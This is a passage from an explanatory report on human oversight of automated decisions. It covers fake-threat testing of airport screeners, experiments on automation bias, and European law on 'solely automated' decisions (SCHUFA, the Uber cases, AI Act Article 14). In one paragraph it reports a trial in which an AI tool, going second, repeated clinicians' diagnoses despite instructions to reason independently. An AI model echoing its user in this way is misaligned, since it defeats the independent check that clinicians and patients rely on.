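At many airports under European Union rules, a screener who finds too few of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fakes.

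The airport can use the fakes to measure *c*, the rate that was missing from the ordinary records in the example of 1,000 recommendations. It can measure *f* from the real bags, because officers search the ones that a screener stops and almost no real bags contain a weapon. If a screener catches 44 of 50 fakes and needlessly stops 30 of 1,000 ordinary bags, *c* is 88% and *f* is 3%. Fifty fakes are too few to judge one person fairly, since the true value of *c* could be from about 76% to 94%. With 400 fakes, the margin would be about three percentage points either way.

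If one bag in a million contained a bomb, this screener would stop about 34,000 harmless bags for every bomb. The check is worthwhile if missing a bomb is more than 34,000 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, which it surely is. Few other reviewers can justify so many false alarms.

The 88% probably overstates the screeners' performance, because some fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the weapon was in an impossible position or somewhere no terrorist would put it, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, and 8% when the weapon was in a bag. Putting more of the fakes in bags would be a simple improvement.

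In 2015 the American government tested its own checkpoints, and staff failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. The test covered the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray, so this figure is not directly comparable with the result on fakes. But the gap between them is a good reason not to treat the result on fakes as the chance of catching a real attacker.

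Screeners can also raise their scores without getting better at finding weapons, either by learning to look for badly merged images or by stopping more bags of every kind. An airport will notice the second tactic only if it tracks *f* as well as *c*.

### Do the fakes make people more alert?

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search images for a rare letter, and mixed in extra images that always contained one. The students then found more of the targets in the regular images, with no more false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, 80% of the extra images contained one letter and 20% the other. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the first letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the second, though the second increase could be chance. Showing screeners fake guns may therefore do little to help them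 notice an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

Telling the students about each extra target after they had answered also helped. Feedback on the extra targets alone makes threats seem more common than they are. When people get feedback after every image, most of it confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches them to expect nothing. This would explain why Caruso and colleagues found that rarity has a larger effect on people who get feedback after every image.

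Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared two ways of using the same amount of labour on simplified, simulated scans. Either two people read every scan, or one person read every scan and used the time saved to read extra scans that always contained a target. With the extra scans, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell scans with targets from scans without them did not convincingly improve. In the first experiment, the average time to clear an image rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics.

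An airport may accept more false alarms because they lengthen the queue, whereas a breast clinic would have to recall more healthy women. In either place, cases with known answers could still be used to measure how well people review, even if they did nothing to improve it.

### Testing reviewers of live targets

A screener who misses a fake gun endangers nobody, because the gun exists only in the image. A fake entry in a live list of bombing targets would need coordinates, and if an officer approved it and the software failed to withdraw it, a missile could hit whatever was there. Officers who knew about the fakes might also approve a doubtful target, assuming the system would cancel it if it was a test.

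For fixed targets, the military could run the test weeks earlier on a copy of the database not connected to any weapon. It could add known schools under old military labels and count how many the staff rejected. This would show whether they open recent images, which is what mattered at Minab. For moving targets, crews could review recordings of past cases with known answers, such as the Uruzgan video. People are probably more careful when they know they are in an exercise, so the results would overstate how well they do in real operations.

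### Deciding before seeing the advice

Most experiments on other ways to keep reviewers alert took place online or in laboratories. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online volunteers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

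| Help | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| AI and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that made people think first | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The explanations did not protect people from wrong advice. Every volunteer with an AI could see explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made people do worse. The designs that made people think first helped, but volunteers using them still did much worse than people with no AI on questions where the AI was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first is better than waiting.

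The volunteers did better when the AI was wrong, but their accuracy across all questions hardly changed, so they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls overriding wrong advice "corrective overriding" and overriding right advice "detrimental overriding".

Volunteers gave the worst ratings to the designs that best kept them from following wrong advice. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A hospital or agency that chooses software by staff preference may therefore pick the version with which staff catch the fewest errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped others.

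Answering before seeing the machine's answer stops people from copying it, as radiologists often did with wrong AI ratings of mammograms, but it can also make them stick to their own mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When the answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for which answers were right.

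A clinician's opinion can also influence the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and Chen) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians made diagnoses with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with ordinary references alone. When it went second, the AI often repeated the clinician's ideas, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the doctor and the AI each make a diagnosis without seeing the other's.

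### Giving a reason for agreeing

Organisations often ask for a reason only when someone overrides the machine, as Polish job centres did, which makes agreeing easier. Asking for a reason either way would remove that difference. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists this practice among the methods that reduce overreliance, but warns that people find the stricter methods frustrating.

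The closest older experiment is a follow-up by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick to their simulated flight task. In 2000 they reported that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. That kind of accountability is stronger than a box on a form, which a busy reviewer can fill with the same sentence every time, so somebody has to read the reasons for at least a sample of cases.

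### Second reviewers

In laboratory baggage searches by Wolfe and colleagues, pairs of people missed about as many rare targets as the better member of each pair did alone. Becker and colleagues note that a later study did find a benefit from adding a second person, so whether it helps is still an open question.

People may find it easier to contradict a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly after a wrong opinion from an AI as after one from a person. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

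### Limits on workload

*When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) analysed four months of airport screeners' results on fake threats. Screeners found fewer of them in longer shifts with many bags a minute, and on those busy shifts the decline began within ten minutes. Busy shifts may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it comes from people doing their real job. European rules normally limit screeners to viewing images for 20 minutes at a time. Live Science reports that detection rose by 16% in a Brussels pilot project that moved screeners to a room away from checkpoint noise.

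Limiting reviewers' hours does not help if they have too little time for each case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

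In selective referral, the software decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer caught 15 of the 50 errors. Suppose the 100 recommendations with the lowest confidence include 30 of those errors. If the same person sees only these 100 and catches 70% of the errors, they find 21 while reviewing a tenth as many cases. The higher rate is plausible because errors are no longer rare and the reviewer can spend more time on each case.

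The MASAI trial of breast screening, which saved the second radiologist for the riskiest scans, supports a milder version of this in real clinics.

Referral can also make reviewers too suspicious. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) cites an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target, and people raised more false alarms. If nearly every case referred to reviewers is bad, they may start refusing good ones, so it helps to mix in some ordinary cases.

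The greater danger is in the cases that nobody reviews. In the example, 20 errors remain among the 900 high-confidence recommendations, where even alert reviewers cannot catch them. The organisation would have to send reviewers a random sample of those cases too. Since only about one in 45 would be wrong, it should add some known errors to the sample to check that the reviewers are still paying attention.

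## European law on when a human decision counts

European law gives people extra rights when a machine, rather than a person, makes a decision about them. A company can therefore avoid granting those rights by having somebody click "confirm", unless a court or regulator decides that the click does not count. The law does not require a bank to test its loan officers with planted cases, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake guns.

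### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Examples include refusing an online loan application or rejecting a job applicant without any human involvement.

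A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the limits on automated decisions to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing.

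The word "solely" is the weak point in Article 22, and Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that it has long worried lawyers. If software refuses a loan and nobody looks at the case, the applicant can demand that a person reconsider it. But if an employee glances at the screen and clicks "refuse", and the law treats that as a human decision, Article 22 no longer applies and the applicant loses that right.

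Europe's data protection regulators saw this problem before the law took effect. In joint guidelines in 2017, they said that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anybody objects. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change that reading. But guidelines do not bind courts, and for five years the EU's highest court did not rule on what Article 22 covered.

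### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a man known in the court papers as OQ after receiving his score. He asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data he considered wrong. SCHUFA told him the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected his complaint, so he sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

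In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ, the loan applicant, would then have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA, the credit agency, could give, and SCHUFA could reply that it had decided nothing.

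The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not examine any lender's files. It therefore did not have to say how much weaker the link between score and refusal could be before a score stopped being a decision.

As a result, the duties in Article 22 can fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The ruling did not ban credit scores. According to Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law validly authorised the practice. DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI* reports that the Hamburg data protection commissioner quickly applied the same reasoning to AI systems that prepare decisions for people.

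The ruling makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely approve the automated result. But whether SCHUFA is making decisions depends on how its customers use its scores, and SCHUFA may not know how often a bank's staff depart from them.

### The Uber drivers and the two reviewers

Uber's software flagged drivers for possible fraud, and two employees on its risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*. Four drivers who lost their accounts said that the software had in effect dismissed them, and they demanded information about how it worked. In March 2021, a court in Amsterdam accepted that the employees' involvement was enough to keep the decisions outside Article 22.

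The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court looked at what the employees had done and found that their reviews were only a symbolic act. An account on the AI Incident Database, apparently from the drivers' side, adds that the employees worked remotely in Krakow, that the drivers had no chance to be heard, and that Uber did not make clear how well qualified the employees were.

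Having two reviewers did not help Uber, because it failed to show that its staff had done more than agree with the software. The ruling shows the value of putting the burden of proof on the company, since Uber knew what had happened in Krakow and the drivers could not have known.

The court found that Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests for information, while a fourth driver had not sufficiently shown this, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their overall weights, so that drivers could challenge the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. Uber was ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, from ADCU, a drivers' union.

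In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber over events between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some with low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and there was no final judgment as of October, when the EDPB published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

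Most of the fine therefore depends on whether anyone was involved at all. This is easier to establish than whether the people involved did anything useful, which was the question the appeal court faced in 2023. A regulator can often tell from records that nobody was involved, but to show that someone was involved and did nothing useful, it has to find out how they worked.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

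The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, managing workers, credit assessment, public benefits, and some policing, border control and court work. Software like Poland's for profiling the unemployed would probably belong to this group. The second covers AI in products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices, and would normally include breast screening software.

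The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could use software like Lavender or Maven to recommend bombing targets without having to meet Article 14.

For a high-risk system, the developer must design it so that the people overseeing it are able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
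- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities must suit the risks and the circumstances. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy. The doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in evaluating AI output still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. A developer could satisfy this part of the article with a warning that staff soon stop noticing.

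The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Reviewers can compare the two faces for themselves, so a second reviewer provides a useful check, although a bad photograph may mislead both.

EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These are among the main uses of the technology, and a false match in them can lead to an arrest. The exception may be sensible when officers have seconds to find a kidnapped child, but the Act does not limit it to emergencies.

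None of this yet applied to Annex III systems in early December 2026. National Law Review reports that an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date for them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date also get a grace period, and most will be covered only if their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model outside Article 14 for years by not making significant changes to its design.

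### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A company can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

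The British definition puts into the statute what European regulators had to read into the word "solely". It also gives companies less reason to pretend that a human made a decision, because a company that admits to automating it has to offer safeguards but does not usually have to stop. However, people lose the protection of a general ban.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out the regulator's view of "meaningful" human involvement. The reviewer should understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. They must review every person's case before the decision takes effect. Designing the system beforehand does not count, and neither does checking a few cases, because the rest get no human involvement. By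 that standard, Utah's acne prescriptions would become solely automated once doctors reviewed only a weekly sample.

The ICO also examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most said the software only supported their decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who has learned to review every score but concentrates on candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button and other candidates in the same process got a proper review.

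That approach seems right, because the people a system favours need the review least, and an average across all candidates would hide how little attention the others received. It is demanding, though, since the employer has to know how its managers treat each group.

The guidance was not yet final in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming. The Information Commission had replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

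### The Supervisor's four conditions

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper describes the job of oversight better than either law does, though it offers no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. The table compares them with the AI Act and with cases in which they were missing.

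| Condition | What the AI Act requires | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | A way to override or stop the system | England's 2020 exam grades, where outside advisers could not change the algorithm's use |
| Relevant information | Enough to understand and interpret the output | Cigna's doctors, who saw two codes and not the patient's file |
| Freedom to disagree | Reviewers with authority and support | Polish clerks, some of whom feared trouble if they changed a profile |
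| Intentions that fit the role | Nothing explicit | Australia's "Robodebt" welfare scheme, where targets rewarded staff for issuing debt notices quickly |

The second row shows a limit of the Act. A reviewer can fully understand a system's output and still have no independent evidence against it, as with the outdated database entry for the school in Minab.

The last condition is the hardest to write into law. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's research centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without that design. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer may therefore have the authority to overrule a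 discriminatory score but not want to use it.

The EDPS also proposes that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the system is automated and protect people accordingly. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but would apply before anybody sued.

### Being able to intervene and doing it

The main objection to these laws is that they can require a person to be able to intervene but seldom test whether anyone does. A bank could give its staff a good display, a course on automation bias and an override button, and meet Article 14 even if nobody ever pressed the button for a good reason. Developers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance before sale, when there are no reviewers to observe. This objection is close to Green's argument that oversight policies legitimise tools without making them safer. Like the American insurance laws,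 the GDPR and the AI Act set no minimum review time per case.

Defenders of the laws can point to four things that bring actual behaviour into view.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs can show that a reviewer confirmed 300 refusals in an hour. But the Act does not generally require them to show how long the reviewer looked at each case or which documents they opened, and an organisation may have deleted the logs by the time someone complains.

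The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how reviewers behave. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its rating in 95% of cases. That rate is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that police accepted the ratings without properly reviewing them.

The duty to choose trained people with real authority rules out the worst arrangements. It would also give a court grounds to examine those people's competence, as the Amsterdam court did when Uber could not show what its staff knew.

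The right to contest lets people challenge the decision itself, using facts that only they may have. The CJEU strengthened this right in February 2025 by ruling that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo reports that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the claim to a regulator or court and can't simply refuse to answer. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions, even if those decisions were not solely automated.

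Like insurance appeals, the right to contest is weak because most people never use it. Article 22 also makes the right somewhat circular, because the applicant gets human intervention only if the earlier review was a sham, and the evidence of that is in the company's files. The Uber drivers overcame this problem because a union and a digital rights group supported them, and because the court expected Uber to supply the evidence.

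The objection is right about the AI Act as written, but less so about the courts, which can examine what reviewers did once someone brings a case. Neither law requires an organisation to measure how many of the machine's errors its reviewers catch. The EDPS calls for standard measures of this kind. Without them, a regulator has little to check a company's assurances against.

### A lender whose staff accept 99% of scores

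Suppose a lender buys scores from an agency, each with a recommendation to lend or refuse, and an employee makes the final decision. Staff depart from the recommendation in 100 of 10,000 applications. An applicant who was refused says that the machine made the decision.

In SCHUFA, the important fact was how often a poor score led to refusal. That rate can vary widely while overall agreement stays the same, so the 99% figure alone does not establish whether the human decision counts.

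| Recommended refusals | Staff lend anyway | Staff refuse despite a good score | Agreement overall | Poor scores that end in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 99% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 99% | 100% |

In the first row, a poor score predicts the lender's decision no better than a coin toss, so it would be hard to call the score the decision. In the third, staff never approve an applicant with a poor score, so the agency's score is very probably the decision under SCHUFA. The same is likely true of the second row, although the CJEU set no percentage and a court could ask what distinguished the 100 applicants who got their loans.

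Under the Amsterdam court's approach, a court would want evidence of whether staff saw pay slips and bank statements or only the score, who trained them, and whether a manager had ever penalised one of them for lending against a recommendation. It would also want records of how long staff spent on each case, separated by score. If they took five minutes over borderline cases and eight seconds over poor scores, the British regulator would probably treat the borderline cases as human decisions and the poor-score cases as solely automated.

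The lender could get the most informative evidence by giving staff a random sample of 500 files with the score hidden, as the trial in Dane County hid the risk score from the judge in half the cases. If their decisions matched the hidden recommendation 80% of the time, compared with 99% when they could see it, then seeing the score changed about 19 decisions in every 100, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. That would be direct evidence that staff draw strongly on the score. If they matched it 98% of the time without seeing it, the lender would have a good argument that staff reach the same conclusions by themselves.

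This would test only whether the staff make the decisions, not whether they make good ones. To find that out, the lender would have to check whether applicants repaid their loans when its staff approved them but the system would have refused them. It could not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lent to a few of them.

Once the rules apply, these figures might create little legal risk for the lender under Article 14, provided that its staff were competent and able to override the score. Losing under the GDPR would not necessarily force it to stop scoring applicants. It could continue if it showed that automated decisions were necessary for its loan contracts, or if applicants had explicitly consented, but it would have to offer human intervention to anyone who asked. Whoever reconsidered a refusal would need the applicant's documents and the authority to reverse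 it.
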